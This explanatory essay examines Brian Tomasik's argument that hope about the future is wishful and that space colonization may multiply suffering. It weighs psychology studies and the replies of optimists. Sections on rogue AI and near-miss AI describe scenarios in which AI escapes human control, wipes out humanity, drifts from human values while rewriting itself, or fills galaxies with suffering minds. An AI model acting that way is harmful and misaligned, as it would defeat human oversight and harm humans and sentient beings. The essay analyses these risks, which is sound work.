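# Brian Tomasik's "Against Wishful Thinking" and the case that the future may hold vast suffering

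## What the essay says and whether people are biased towards hope

*Against Wishful Thinking* is a short essay by the American researcher Brian Tomasik about how much suffering the future may hold. He wrote it in April 2013 and last updated it in February 2015. Tomasik argues that people who expect technology to end suffering, or humanity's future to be mostly happy, tend to believe this because the alternative is depressing. He also argues that their hope may do harm by increasing support for space colonization, meaning the spread of humans, their descendants or their machines to other planets and stars. He expects colonization to create far more suffering than it relieves.

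Tomasik, born in 1987, studied computer science, mathematics and statistics at Swarthmore College and worked as a software engineer at Microsoft from 2009 to 2013. According to his biography on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can, he perhaps did more than anyone else to establish the field of wild animal welfare. In 2013 he co-founded the Foundational Research Institute, which became the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2020. The Center hosts the essay, and Tomasik also lists it on his own website, *Essays on Reducing Suffering*.

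Tomasik was writing against two kinds of optimism. The philosopher David Pearce had proposed the Hedonistic Imperative, a programme to abolish suffering through biotechnology and replace it with varying degrees of well-being. Many other altruists were working to reduce extinction risk (the risk that humanity, or all intelligent life that began on Earth, dies out) because they hoped humanity would have a bright future if it survived.

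### Total suffering and net value

Classical utilitarians hold that the best outcome has the greatest sum of happiness minus suffering, while negative utilitarians hold that reducing suffering matters most, or is all that matters. In *Is my suffering focus a bias*, a later essay on his website, Tomasik distinguishes a weak form of the negative view, in which happiness counts but equally intense suffering counts for more, from a strong form, in which no amount of happiness can outweigh suffering. Anyone who doesn't hold the strong form needs an exchange rate for how much happiness makes up for a given amount of suffering.

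If a future contains H units of happiness and S units of suffering, and a person's exchange rate is k, then its net value for that person is H − kS. Suppose, for illustration, that humanity either stays on Earth and produces 10 units of happiness and 5 of suffering, or settles the galaxy and produces 1,000 and 100. Settlement multiplies total suffering by twenty. It is still much better than staying on Earth at an exchange rate of 1, with a net value of 900 against 5, but much worse at an exchange rate of 20, with −1,000 against −90.

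The distinction matters because Tomasik is less gloomy about happiness than the tone of the 2013 essay suggests. In the later piece he finds it plausible that space colonization would produce ten, or maybe a hundred, times as much expected happiness as expected suffering. He still calls the far future bad because he gives suffering much more weight than happiness. He might accept that mild pleasure for about 100 people outweighs mild pain for one, but he is unsure whether billions of years of happiness could outweigh a minute of burning alive, or whether no amount could. A classical utilitarian could accept his estimates of future happiness and suffering and conclude that colonization is a very good idea.

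*Against Wishful Thinking* shifts between the two measures. Its summary is about total suffering, specifically whether humanity's future will reduce more suffering than it creates. Later, Tomasik writes about "the sign of the value of the future", which depends on an exchange rate he never states.

### The steps of the argument

Tomasik begins by quoting Wikipedia's definition of wishful thinking, which is forming beliefs based on what is pleasant to imagine instead of on evidence. He then speculates about why people do it. Optimism may make people look more competent than they are, or it may actually make them more successful. Wishful thinking may also be an accident of evolution, because imagining bad outcomes feels bad and so people do it less than they should. He gives belief in heaven as an example of a view people hold because they want it to be true.

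Tomasik adds that society's leaders have rarely lived through torture, starvation, serious violence or paralysing mental illness, and that humans as a species have long lives and sit at the top of the food chain. Errors caused by inexperience are different from wishful thinking. Someone with no desire to be deceived could still misjudge starvation because they have never been near it, and better information might correct the mistake.

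Tomasik thinks these errors make people too optimistic about life in the wild, where most animals live for days or weeks and then die painfully. He thinks they also make people too optimistic about the future. Optimists forget that military and economic forces will probably shape artificial intelligence more than altruists do, that Darwinian competition may displace human values, and that great intelligence need not bring compassion. Their hope leads them to favour technological development and space colonization, although more computing power makes it possible to run more computations that suffer. Tomasik concludes that altruists should show people the true extent of suffering.

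Most of this is assertion. Tomasik puts no probability on the claim that colonization will multiply suffering. The essay does not contain the term "s-risk", now the usual name for a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond all that has occurred on Earth. He says he will mostly leave the origins of wishful thinking to psychologists, who disagree about its origins and about other aspects of it.

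### Do people expect what they want?

Much of the research builds on Weinstein's *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (1980). Weinstein asked 258 college students how their own chances of experiencing 42 events compared with their classmates'. Overall, the students rated their chances as above average for good events and below average for bad ones. Individual chances must average out to the group's average, so this looked like a bias in the group as a whole.

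In a critique that reused Weinstein's title, Harris and Hahn (2011) showed that unbiased people would produce much the same data. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, illustrate the problem with lung cancer, which about 6% of people in the UK develop. If everybody already knew whether they would get it, the unlucky 6% would circle +3 on the usual scale, which runs from −3 (much less likely than the average person) to +3 (much more likely). The other 94%, who really are at less risk than average, would circle −1. The mean would be 0.06 × 3 + 0.94 × (−1) = −0.76, which a researcher would record as optimism, although every answer was correct. Small samples make this worse, since they more often include too few of the unlucky minority than too many. With five such people in a hundred instead of six, the mean drops to −0.80. People also tend to overestimate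 how common rare events are. Fewer of them find warning signs in themselves than the inflated rate would imply, so their self-ratings come out low.

If this explanation is right, a group of accurate people should look pessimistic about rare good events, because most of them will miss out. A real bias towards hope would not produce this pattern. Harris and colleagues asked 102 female students at Cardiff University to rate their chances of experiencing 40 events compared with the average, using good events that were rarer than Weinstein's. On a scale from −5 to +5, the mean rating was −0.32 for bad events and −0.46 for good ones, so the students thought themselves less likely than average to experience either. How common they believed an event to be explained 58.4% of the variation in ratings between events, while its desirability had no significant effect of its own. Four further studies in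 the paper found no leftover optimism, and in two of them people overestimated the chance of severe outcomes relative to neutral ones.

That counts against the Wikipedia passage Tomasik quotes, which says studies have "consistently" found that people overpredict good outcomes, but it doesn't refute his argument. Shepperd and colleagues point out in *Taking Stock of Unrealistic Optimism* that researchers have measured optimism against other people and against absolute standards, for both individuals and groups, and that the criticisms apply mainly to group-level comparisons with other people. A forecast about humanity's future involves no comparison with the average person, so Weinstein's method is not a good test of the bias Tomasik has in mind, whatever its results.

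*Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) provides better support. In five experiments, 1,714 participants identified visual patterns, some of which could bring an electric shock or a loss of money. They were worse at recognising the patterns that threatened them. The effect was stronger when the patterns were more ambiguous, and paying participants for accuracy reduced it only where extra effort could clear up the ambiguity. This fits Tomasik's evolutionary guess well, since the far future is very ambiguous. But the wishful thinking disappeared when participants stood to gain money. If that carries over to the far future, people will underrate its horrors without necessarily overrating its joys. It may not carry over, because the shocks threatened the participants themselves during the experiment, while the suffering Tomasik worries about would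 fall on other beings long after his readers are dead.

For *The Heart Trumps the Head*, Tappin, van der Leer and McKay (2017) ran a preregistered study (one whose plan is fixed in advance) on the 2016 US presidential election. They asked 900 people who they wanted to win and who they thought would win, then showed them evidence pointing one way or the other. People revised their forecasts more when the evidence favoured the candidate they wanted, whether or not it agreed with what they had believed before. In a forecasting survey, *What will mobile and virtual work look like in the future*, experts on the future of work tended to think a scenario more probable the more desirable they found it, with a correlation of 0.33 for the present and 0.43 for the future. These correlations are weak evidence of bias, because people work to bring about what they want and sometimes succeed.

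So wishful thinking probably exists, at least about threats and about contests where people have taken sides. None of these experiments measures how much it affects beliefs about the next million years.

### The sunny-day figure

Tomasik backs his remark about comfortable lives with one statistic. He writes that stock markets at 26 leading exchanges have historically returned 0.088% more per day on sunny days than on overcast ones, "or 24.8% per year". He cites a 2001 magazine item, and both percentages also appear in an Ohio State University press release, *Sunny Days At The Stock Exchange Give Lift To Market, Study Says* (2001).

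The study behind Tomasik's claim is *Good Day Sunshine*, by David Hirshleifer and Tyler Shumway. Their August 2001 manuscript does report a gap of 0.088% between the returns on a fully overcast day and a sunny one. But in the manuscript, 24.8% is New York's annualized return on perfectly sunny days, compared with 8.7% on perfectly cloudy ones, while Tomasik gives 24.8% as the annual gap. His arithmetic is still sound, because 0.088% a day compounds to about 24.8% over 252 trading days, and the match between the two numbers may be a coincidence. His figure compares a year of unbroken sunshine with a year of unbroken cloud.

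The effect is tiny. Cloud cover explained 0.02% of the variation in daily returns, and Hirshleifer and Shumway concluded in the version published in 2003 that fairly modest trading costs would wipe out the gains from exploiting it. Kim (2017), in *Stock returns and investors' mood*, argues that the effect is probably spurious, because pooling so many observations makes almost any difference statistically significant. Even if it is real, it shows only that mood affects judgement, which would make investors too pessimistic on cloudy days as readily as too optimistic on sunny ones.

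### What a bias among optimists can prove

If optimists believe in a good future because they want one, their belief loses some or all of its weight as evidence, but nothing more follows. If people would predict a good future 90% of the time whether or not one was coming, a listener who thought it 50% likely should still think so after hearing the prediction. If people would predict it 90% of the time when it was coming and 60% of the time when it was not, the same listener should move up to 60%, despite the bias. Wishful thinking would be evidence of a bad future only if people were more hopeful when the future was going to be bad, and nobody has shown that. Tomasik therefore needs his separate claims about computing power, competition and compassion, and he has to support them without appealing to psychology.

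Tomasik also mentions depressive realism, the hypothesis that depressed people judge more accurately than others, and says that it has some empirical support but remains controversial. The hypothesis goes back to a 1979 experiment in which students pressed a button and judged how much control they had over a green light. The depressed students were better at noticing when they had no control.

Later studies have given the hypothesis little support. Neuroscience News, in *New Study Undermines the Theory That Depressed People Are Just More Realistic*, describes an attempt by Amelia Dev, Don Moore and colleagues to repeat the experiment with 246 online workers and 134 students. In each of 40 rounds, participants chose whether to press a button and then saw whether a light came on. For some, the button did nothing, and the light came on in either a quarter or three quarters of the rounds. For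 the rest, the button gave partial control. Among the students, depression made little difference to how much control they thought they had. Among the online workers, the more depressed people overestimated their control, the reverse of the original finding. In *Depressive realism and clinical depression* (2010), however, patients with major depression underestimated their control in a task where they did have some. These studies measured perceived control, not forecasting. A LessWrong review, *Moderately more than you wanted to know*, discusses a study of sports predictions in which the more depressed forecasters strayed further from the base rates, especially for rare events, and were less accurate.

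Concern about suffering is not the same as depression, and Tomasik reports feeling about an average amount of pleasure. But he suspects that he is abnormally anxious when he imagines extreme pain, and thinks the esophagitis he had as a teenager may have contributed. He also notices that he is a little more willing to let happiness outweigh moderate suffering when he is in a good mood.

The objection Tomasik takes most seriously comes from Carl Shulman, who applies the essay's point about sheltered leaders to happiness. Evolution made humans' worst pains more intense than their best pleasures, because a deadly injury reduces an animal's offspring by more than any single success can increase them. Artificial minds need not have that limit on happiness. If people who have never starved underrate starvation, then everyone may underrate such intense happiness, since no one has felt it. Tomasik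 accepts that his intuition probably does come from this accident of evolution, but he keeps it. He replies that all moral views are biases that people choose to keep, and that experiencing extreme happiness would change his motives more than it would inform him.

This is at least a consistent defence of his exchange rate, but it doesn't defend his forecasts, because nobody can choose how likely an outcome is. He largely concedes Shulman's factual point that future beings could probably create happiness as intense as torture, though he doubts that they will want to. Someone who finds burning alive so overwhelming might also overestimate how likely it is. The two studies in which Harris and colleagues found people overestimating the chance of severe outcomes are a reason to take that possibility seriously.

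## Tomasik's case that spreading into space would multiply suffering

Tomasik's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011, last updated in 2019) contains most of the argument missing from *Against Wishful Thinking*. He argues that human values may not control the future, and that space colonization would probably increase total suffering even if they did.

### Who controls the future

Tomasik starts with a scenario from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. If many agents compete for resources, the winners may be those that spend no effort on fun, leisure or relationships, and they could eventually replace everyone else. Bostrom thought that only a singleton, a single agent or government able to control how civilization develops, could prevent this.

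In *Summary of My Beliefs and Values on Big Questions*, a table of his probabilities for various claims, Tomasik gives a 72% chance that a singleton will eventually control Earth. He doubts that it would carry on human values. The builders of an AI might give it a goal that humans find pointless, or they might care mostly about their own gain. An AI that starts with human values may lose them as it rewrites itself. Tomasik credits Caspar Oesterheld with suggesting that a singleton expecting competition from aliens might rush to build more powerful successors without being able to check their goals.

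One proposal for avoiding all this is coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of an AI that acts on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought longer. Tomasik gives a 0.5% chance that if humans build artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with abilities as broad as a human's), its design will be very close to this.

Tomasik disagrees with people who expect a superintelligence to discover the moral truth and act on it. He doubts that there is a moral truth, and adds that an intelligent agent need not care about one anyway. Many brilliant people, for example, know how much farm animals suffer and still eat meat. The second point is stronger because it holds even if there is a moral truth. But it shows only that powerful agents might not prevent suffering, and Tomasik's case also requires that they do something that causes it.

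In *How Likely Is a Far-Future Utopia?*, Tomasik (2017) thinks a utopia would be unlikely even if human values of some sort stayed in control, partly because people disagree about what one would be. Yudkowsky had compared some differences between people's values to a choice of pizza toppings, which an AI could leave to each person. Tomasik replies that many values conflict more directly. Some people would want the freedom to simulate nature, including predators, while others would want to protect the simulated prey. Some would call it dystopian to fix society's values permanently, while others would fear losing their ideals if those values weren't fixed.

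He also doesn't expect abundance to end these conflicts. Middle-class people in rich countries have what they need, and they still bully, envy and try to control one another. Scarcity might also return, because some agents can use any amount of matter, such as a utilitarian who wants as many happy minds as possible or an egoist who wants endless copies of himself. The agents that want the most resources will tend to gather the most and multiply until resources run short again.

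Tomasik also thinks despots might control AGI, or values might drift over thousands of years into something people today would reject. He thinks the best hope for anything like a utopia is a stable compromise among all of humanity, but he expects whoever is powerful when AGI arrives to largely set its terms.

His broadest argument is historical. People might once have expected democracy or the Internet to bring about an ideal society, but both turned out to have serious flaws. This is a good reason not to expect perfection, but a future far short of utopia could still contain less suffering than the present. Tomasik himself accepts that democracy is plausibly better than the alternatives. He also admits that he hasn't thought about the topic in great depth. The point about endless appetites matters most for his larger case, because it suggests that somebody will use nearly all available resources.

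### Where the suffering would come from

Tomasik thinks that for most ways colonization might reduce suffering, there is a matching way it might increase suffering at least as much. He begins with wild animals. Humans might make other planets habitable, or send out small capsules of life that could evolve there. He thinks this would be easier than the missions Pearce proposes to relieve suffering on inhabited planets. More planets can probably support life than already have it, and we know that Earth's animals can suffer, which we don't know about any aliens.

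But making a planet habitable would take at least thousands of years, and Tomasik expects human-level digital intelligence within a few hundred years at most. Digital minds don't need habitable planets, so digital copies of wildlife may be a greater danger than real wildlife. Tomasik (2014), in *Will Space Colonization Multiply Wild-Animal Suffering?*, includes virtual ecosystems full of sentient digital animals among the risks.

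People might run such simulations because they enjoy nature, but Tomasik also expects practical uses. A superintelligence might simulate evolution on many kinds of planet to learn what kinds of aliens exist, and most of the simulated animals would die in pain soon after birth. Scientists might explore the range of possible minds by running enormous numbers of programs that learn from reward and punishment. Rival AIs might simulate battles in such detail that the simulated fighters could suffer.

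In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014), Tomasik argues that planners may be unable to get accurate predictions from simple models that take little computing power and contain no sentient beings. He cites Stephen Wolfram's principle of computational irreducibility, according to which some systems can be predicted accurately only by running them in full. Brains and ecosystems may be such systems. But planners often make do with rough answers, and the principle doesn't determine how much detail they would consider worth computing.

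An AI that dislikes suffering might still cause it. According to a paper on fail-safe AI from the Center on Long-Term Risk, such an AI may not delay its plans in order to prevent accidental suffering if it values simulated happiness highly enough. The paper also describes a scenario in which the creators of the first superintelligence tell it to give every living person a planet or a galaxy, with no rules about what happens there. Some of the owners might enjoy watching others get hurt.

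Tomasik is also concerned about suffering subroutines, parts of a larger computer system that do useful work and may suffer. An advanced AI might run huge numbers of small learning programs, some similar enough to the brain's pain processes to count as suffering. He thinks they might be useful to any advanced AI, whether or not humans inspired its design, and that profit and power may matter more to its owners than pity. This concern depends heavily on his view of consciousness, because he judges a system mainly by what it does and not by what it is made of. Someone who thinks only biological brains can suffer will not share it.

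Finally, Tomasik finds it plausible that something nobody has thought of will cause most future suffering. New discoveries could also reduce suffering, and some people give this as a reason to keep humanity alive to learn more. But he expects that most humans who found a vast new source of computing power would use it to run more minds. He allows that some discoveries would mainly help. For example, people might learn that ordinary physical processes involve suffering and find an easy way to re-engineer them. He sees perhaps a 10% chance that, after enough reflection, he would come to think that large parts of the universe contain such suffering.

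### The energy argument

Tomasik would expect space colonization to increase total suffering even if every planet within reach were full of suffering wildlife and the colonizers were committed to ending it, because life on planets uses only a tiny fraction of the energy that stars give off. Earth intercepts about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, and machines around the Sun could capture far more and use it to run minds. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) cites an estimate by Bostrom that a single star might support 10^25 minds. If one in a trillion of those minds were in agony, that would be ten trillion minds, more than a thousand times the number of people alive today.

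Total suffering equals the energy a civilization uses multiplied by the suffering it creates per unit of energy. If energy use rises by a factor of a billion, suffering per unit must fall by the same factor to keep the total constant. Tomasik concludes that total suffering would probably grow unless suffering were exceedingly rare among the new minds.

This is his best argument because it doesn't require anyone to be cruel. But it assumes that colonizers will use much of the energy for minds, and that they won't be able to design nearly all the suffering out of them. Pain in animals evolved without regard to their welfare, but engineers might have a reason to prevent it in the minds they build. A civilization that had done so completely could use a whole galaxy's energy without creating any suffering. The same multiplication applies to happiness, so the argument supports a claim about total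 suffering but doesn't settle whether the future would be good or bad on balance.

### AI that escapes human control

Someone who cared only about total suffering might welcome an AI that killed all life on Earth and then destroyed any life it found elsewhere. The usual example is a paperclip maximizer, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Tomasik thinks an AI able to wipe out humanity would have to be generally intelligent and would do much more than make paperclips. It would have reason to do science, perhaps with experiments on sentient creatures. It would also need robots to run its mines and factories, and artificial engineers to design them, and some of these might be sentient too.

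In his essay on AI, Tomasik compares a typical rogue AI with a human-inspired one by giving each a set of scores in arbitrary units. He says he made up the scores. Negative scores stand for suffering caused and positive scores for suffering prevented.

| Source | Rogue AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering subroutines | −20 | −30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
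| Strange or extreme projects | −10 | not scored |
| Simulations that humans value for themselves, such as games | not scored | −100 |
| Sadists with computing power | not scored | −15 |
| Wild animals that environmentalists preserve | not scored | −0.2 |
| Environmentalists' simulations of nature | not scored | −3 |
| Discoveries that allow more physics to exist | −100 | −70 |
| Unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | not scored | +50 |
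| Total | −210 | −228.2 |

Human empathy makes experiments less harmful in the human-inspired case, but humans are also more likely to want large numbers of conscious simulations, and some of those would go badly. Changing the score for valued simulations from −100 to −80 would reverse the ranking and make the rogue AI worse. Tomasik is similarly uncertain in his table of beliefs, where he gives a 52% chance that human-controlled AGI would result in less expected suffering than uncontrolled AGI.

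In *My beliefs* (2015), Pablo Stafforini, a friend of Tomasik's and a classical utilitarian, disagrees with the whole left-hand column. He thinks uncontrolled AGI will probably cause no suffering, while human-controlled AGI will cause some suffering and much more happiness. He also rejects what he describes as Tomasik's view that whether something suffers depends roughly on whether we decide to care about it, and better forecasts of what an uncontrolled AGI would build could not settle that disagreement.

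Tomasik also worries about an AI whose makers get its values almost right. Suppose they want it to create huge numbers of happy simulated people, but it leaves out some detail to save computing power. The resulting minds might be slightly abnormal and suffer from severe mental illness. A paperclip maximizer has less reason to create human-like minds, whereas this AI would fill galaxies with these flawed ones.

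Tomasik's extreme example is an AI that has a perfect description of human values but, because of a sign error, minimizes them instead of maximizing them. He hopes this is unrealistic, but uses it to show how concern about suffering could backfire. Suppose an ordinary future would contain one millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. Preventing all of that suffering would avoid a millionth of the maximum, while an AI with the sign error would create the maximum. With these made-up numbers, trying to give the AI a concern for suffering does more harm than good if the chance of a sign error is much above one in a million.

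The risk of an AI narrowly missing human values is close to zero if nobody tries to give it those values, and zero if the attempt succeeds completely. The risk peaks somewhere in between, so further work on alignment could raise or lower it. Tomasik doesn't conclude that near misses are worse overall, because a slightly misaligned AI might avoid the worst kinds of agony, while a paperclip maximizer's goals wouldn't rule out causing them.

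*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an article on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence with almost every human value, but no preference for novelty, would not necessarily create a good future. Such a future could lose most of its value without anyone suffering, though, so Tomasik also needs to claim that the AI's mistake would be painful for the minds it created. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* warns that even complete success in aligning powerful AI with society's present values could preserve society's moral blind spots and even lock them in.

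### Whether aliens would do worse

If humans don't colonize a region of space, someone else may do so later. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* raises the possibility that aliens or uncontrolled AI would do worse than humans, which would be a reason to keep humanity going. Tomasik works through a simple version of this argument.

He supposes that colonization guided by human values would score −0.5 units of suffering and colonization by aliens −1. If humans were sure to stay in control, they should colonize whenever the probability P that aliens would otherwise come is above 0.5. But competition or a rogue AI might take over Earth's expansion, and Tomasik scores that outcome at −1 as well. If Q is the probability of such a takeover, the expected scores are:

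- Earth colonizes: −1 × Q − 0.5 × (1 − Q)
- Earth does not colonize: −1 × P

When Q is 0.5, the first line comes to −0.75, so colonizing is better only if P is above 0.75. Tomasik finds it hard to be that confident about aliens when nobody knows why we have seen no sign of them, though he mentions one argument that future aliens are quite likely. In his table of beliefs, he assigns 67% to the Rare Earth hypothesis, which says we see no aliens because complex life arises on few planets.

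All of these inputs are guesses. Tomasik chose −0.5 and −1 for the sake of argument, and he suspects that 0.5 is too low for Q, given how often one ruling power has replaced another. If human-guided colonization scores −h, colonizing is better when P > Q + h(1 − Q). With h at 0.5, the threshold is 0.6 if Q is 0.2, and 0.9 if Q is 0.8. If human-guided colonization is as bad as the alien kind, the threshold is 1 and colonizing is never better. Tomasik's scores for AI point in that direction, since he rates the human-inspired future slightly worse than the rogue one. He also notes that simulations run by humans are more likely to contain minds like ours, and so more of what we would recognize as suffering.

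In another version, aliens are as likely as humans to lose control to a rogue AI, whose score H can differ from −1. If Q is 0.5, colonizing is better when P > (H − 0.5)/(H − 1). The threshold is 0.5 if rogue AIs cause no suffering, and about 0.83 if they cause twice as much as aliens. Tomasik says such calculations are a main reason he remains unsure whether colonization would raise or lower total suffering.

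### What the estimates measure

Overall, Tomasik estimates about a 70% chance that space colonization by humans or their descendants would cause more suffering than it reduces. This estimate leaves out happiness and any compromise between people who want to reduce suffering and people who want to settle space. His table of beliefs gives 72%, and he describes most of its numbers as "quick intuitive guesses".

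The 70% includes even small increases in suffering, so it is not the probability of an s-risk. It is also not the probability of what Sotala and Gloor call a "net suffering outcome", a time when more people have mostly unhappy lives than mostly happy ones.

Stafforini's table shows how easy it is to confuse these questions. In 2015 he copied Tomasik's list of claims and filled in his own probabilities before looking at Tomasik's. Tomasik had given a 71% probability to the claim that human-inspired colonization of space would "cause net suffering", while Stafforini gave it 1%. Stafforini had read the claim as meaning more suffering than happiness, which he thought unlikely because the agents shaping the future would strongly prefer happiness. He added that he would say 99% if Tomasik meant more suffering than there was before colonization.

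Tomasik later reworded the claim. In September 2020 he explained the misunderstanding in the comments on Michael Dickens's post *"Disappointing Futures" Might Be As Important As Existential Risks*. Stafforini replied that he put very little weight on his 2015 answers and no longer endorsed either the 1% or the 99%. In *My beliefs, updated*, Stafforini gives 10% to the claim in its original wording and no new figure to replace the 99%.

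In giving the 99% figure, Stafforini was comparing suffering after colonization with suffering before it. Tomasik instead compares colonization with what would happen without it, including any suffering among aliens that humans might prevent. This difference helps explain why the optimist gave the higher number.

In the same thread, Tomasik answered the question as Stafforini had read it. He put the chance that human-inspired colonization would create more suffering than happiness, by a typical classical utilitarian's measure, slightly below 50%. He started from 50% because it seems unclear whether a random collection of minds would contain more suffering or more happiness. Altruistic or fairly equal societies could produce a large surplus of happiness. But in many past regimes a few people oppressed everyone else, and future societies might ignore most sentient beings, as people ignore most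 animals now. He added that a few improbable futures may account for most of the expected value, and that very good ones are plausibly more likely than very bad ones.

That explains how he can also think that expected happiness may be ten or a hundred times expected suffering. Imagine 100 equally likely futures. 49 of them contain 2 units of suffering and 1 of happiness, 50 contain 1 of suffering and 2 of happiness, and the last contains 1 of suffering and 5,000 of happiness. Suffering exceeds happiness in nearly half of these futures, yet expected happiness is about 35 times expected suffering. Whether to take the gamble still depends on how much happiness is needed to outweigh a unit of suffering, and Tomasik sets that exchange rate very high.

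Tomasik's *Omelas and Space Colonization* defends giving suffering so much weight. In Ursula K. Le Guin's 1973 story, the happiness of the city of Omelas depends on keeping one child in misery in a locked room. Tomasik argues that anyone who thinks Omelas should not exist ought to have doubts about space colonization, where he expects a far higher ratio of suffering to happiness. One could object that Omelas needs its victim, whereas a spacefaring civilization might in theory eliminate suffering. He replies that the citizens of Omelas don't want the child to suffer either, and that nobody can reduce the risk of terrible futures far enough.

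The comparison will persuade only people who already object to Omelas. Tomasik didn't object when he read the story in 2006, because he thought the joy of so many people could outweigh one child's misery. By 2013 he had decided that happiness had no intrinsic value, and by 2022 he thought it had a tiny amount. His published estimates of the chance that colonization would increase total suffering have stayed between 70% and 72%.

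## The case for expecting a good future, and the replies to it

### Engineering suffering away

David Pearce still thinks that biotechnology can abolish suffering. In *Avoiding Ethical Catastrophes* (2026), a talk for the Sentient Futures Summit, he proposes rewriting the genomes of humans and other animals so that none of them ever feels worse than neutral. Pain warns an animal of damage, and Pearce would replace it with a warning that doesn't hurt. An injury might lower an animal's mood from blissful to merely pleasant, and the drop would make it pull away.

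Pearce would extend this to the wild. AI would monitor the whole planet, and gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population faster than normal inheritance, could adjust the moods and fertility of hundreds of thousands of species. Contraception would replace starvation and predation as the control on animal numbers, and predators would become plant-eaters. He expects immense opposition from ecologists, bioethicists and the public, and suggests starting with pilot studies.

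Pearce has also explored sending AI-driven missions to relieve suffering on other planets. In an older reply to an objection on his website, he suggests that self-replicating probes could reach the whole galaxy over millions or tens of millions of years. Since we see no sign of other spacefaring civilizations, he tentatively concludes that the responsibility is ours. He accepts that if Earth had the only sentient life within reach, ending suffering here would fulfill humanity's duty. This reason for settling space therefore depends on whether there is suffering life elsewhere within reach, which nobody knows.

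In a 2018 article on extinction risk, Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz estimated whether such rescues could make up for the suffering that colonization creates. They assumed that our descendants would put 40 times as many resources into altruistic aims as into cruel ones, and concluded that the rescues would prevent more suffering than colonization creates. In a 2021 critique, Anthony DiGiovanni accepted their other numbers but thought the ratio should be 10 at most, because people who mean to help may want to spread life and so increase suffering as a side effect. At 10 to 1, the rescues no longer make up for the harm, though neither ratio comes from data.

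DiGiovanni also points out that even a tiny chance of creating far more wild animals could outweigh Pearce's work on Earth. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that humanity's descendants fill a million Earth-sized planets with wildlife, or run simulations on that scale, that adds one Earth's worth of wild animals in expectation, enough to cancel the benefit of curing all the suffering in nature here.

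Tomasik (2016), in *Why I Don't Focus on the Hedonistic Imperative*, credits Pearce with much of his concern about suffering, but he expects machines to replace biological life. He thinks it more than 50% likely that most life on Earth will disappear within a few centuries. If civilization collapses before then, nobody will have the resources to re-engineer ecosystems. He also doubts that people would want to. People still argue over using gene drives against mosquitoes, which could save over a million human lives a year, so he finds it almost unimaginable that they would take larger risks for insects.

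Even if people adopted Pearce's technology, Tomasik thinks competition might force them to give it up. Evolution produced both happiness and suffering instead of gradients of bliss, so suffering may have some advantage, and people who kept it could outcompete those who didn't. But natural selection wouldn't favor a pleasant signal over an unpleasant one that worked equally well, so the existence of pain doesn't show that pain works better. Pearce hasn't yet shown that his alternative works as well, either.

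Pearce and Tomasik disagree most deeply about whether machines could feel. Pearce conjectures that ordinary digital computers can't solve the binding problem, the question of how separate events in a brain come together into one unified experience. If so, a digital superintelligence would feel nothing and have "no more moral status than a rock". Tomasik replies that even someone who believes this should allow some chance of being wrong, and that this chance matters because there may be vastly more digital minds than biological ones. If there were a million digital minds for every animal, a 1% chance that they could feel would mean an expected ten thousand feeling machines per animal. Pearce would need to be more than 99.9999% sure that machines can't feel before the animals mattered more.

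That is a good reason not to ignore digital minds, but it gives no reason to think they would experience more suffering than happiness. Pearce's conjecture would also weaken the case of other optimists, because if computers can't feel, most of the happiness that classical utilitarians hope for in space would never exist.

### Whether people get what they aim for

Other optimists argue more simply that people want good things for themselves and others far more often than they want to cause harm, so people should get more of what is good as they become more powerful.

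Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, describes two ways people could bring about a good future. Self-interested people could bargain with each other and create a world that is good to live in, or altruists could use their influence to make the world better. Christiano relies mainly on the altruists, because self-interested people have little reason to create large, happy populations. They might instead fill the universe with automation that feels nothing or with minds that want to survive but have no joy. He thinks altruists would produce most of the future's value even if they controlled only 1% of its resources.

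This conflicts with Bostrom's worry that competition will eliminate everyone who spends effort on anything except winning. Christiano answers that anyone who cares about the distant future has a reason to survive and gather resources first, whatever they plan to use them for later. An altruist who wants a universe of happy people would compete just as hard as an egoist who wants a universe of copies of himself. Animals can't plan like this, and humans can't reliably pass their values on to their children. Machines might do both, and in that case he expects selection to favour patience over selfishness.

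DiGiovanni objects that patient agents aren't necessarily kind. A paperclip maximizer also plans for the long term, and so might a superintelligent sadist or a dictator who expects to live for thousands of years. According to Brauner and Grosse-Holz, Tomasik considers Christiano's argument valid, but he notes that humane values have only mild control over the present and he would be surprised if they had much more in the far future.

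In *What We Owe the Future*, William MacAskill also argues from what people intend. He says people use resources to get what they want, so good outcomes are easy to explain, while bad ones tend to be side effects and real malevolence is rare. The forum post *An Argument for Why the Future May Be Good* says humans are "not evil, just lazy". It argues that they tolerate suffering when avoiding it takes effort, but that the most efficient solutions to problems don't seem to involve suffering and technology will make it easier to avoid. The post concludes that there will be less net suffering, so the future will be good. Tomasik's energy argument applies here too, because total suffering can grow even while suffering per mind falls.

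Brauner and Grosse-Holz give the most careful version of the optimistic argument. They compare what future agents will want with what we would want after long reflection. The agents might share our aims, be indifferent to them, or want the exact opposite. There are so many possible goals that agents whose values drift away from ours will almost always end up indifferent to what we want. A paperclip maximizer, for example, has no particular dislike of flourishing life. So we should expect agents to put far more effort into deliberately creating what we value than what we hate.

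They accept that indifferent agents could do great harm to sentient tools, the animals or digital minds those agents use for work. But for the same resources, minds built to be happy might experience far more happiness than minds built for work would experience suffering. If so, the happiness created by a few altruists could outweigh the suffering that many indifferent agents cause as a side effect.

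This depends on how much happiness and suffering a given amount of energy can produce. In a 2012 blog post, Carl Shulman argued that the most efficient hardware for pleasure would produce as many units of pleasure per joule as the most efficient hardware for pain would produce units of pain. Knutsson (2017) replies that nobody has defined the units. To say whether fear or pride takes less energy, we would need to know what counts as one unit of each. One proposed unit is the smallest difference a subject can notice, but a machine designed to have as many of these as possible might not seem to be suffering very badly. Knutsson adds that hardware for pain could take fewer resources to develop even if it used the same energy to run, and that pain might reach greater intensities even if the totals were equal. These objections leave Shulman's claim of equal efficiency with little support, though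 they don't show that suffering would take less energy to produce than happiness.

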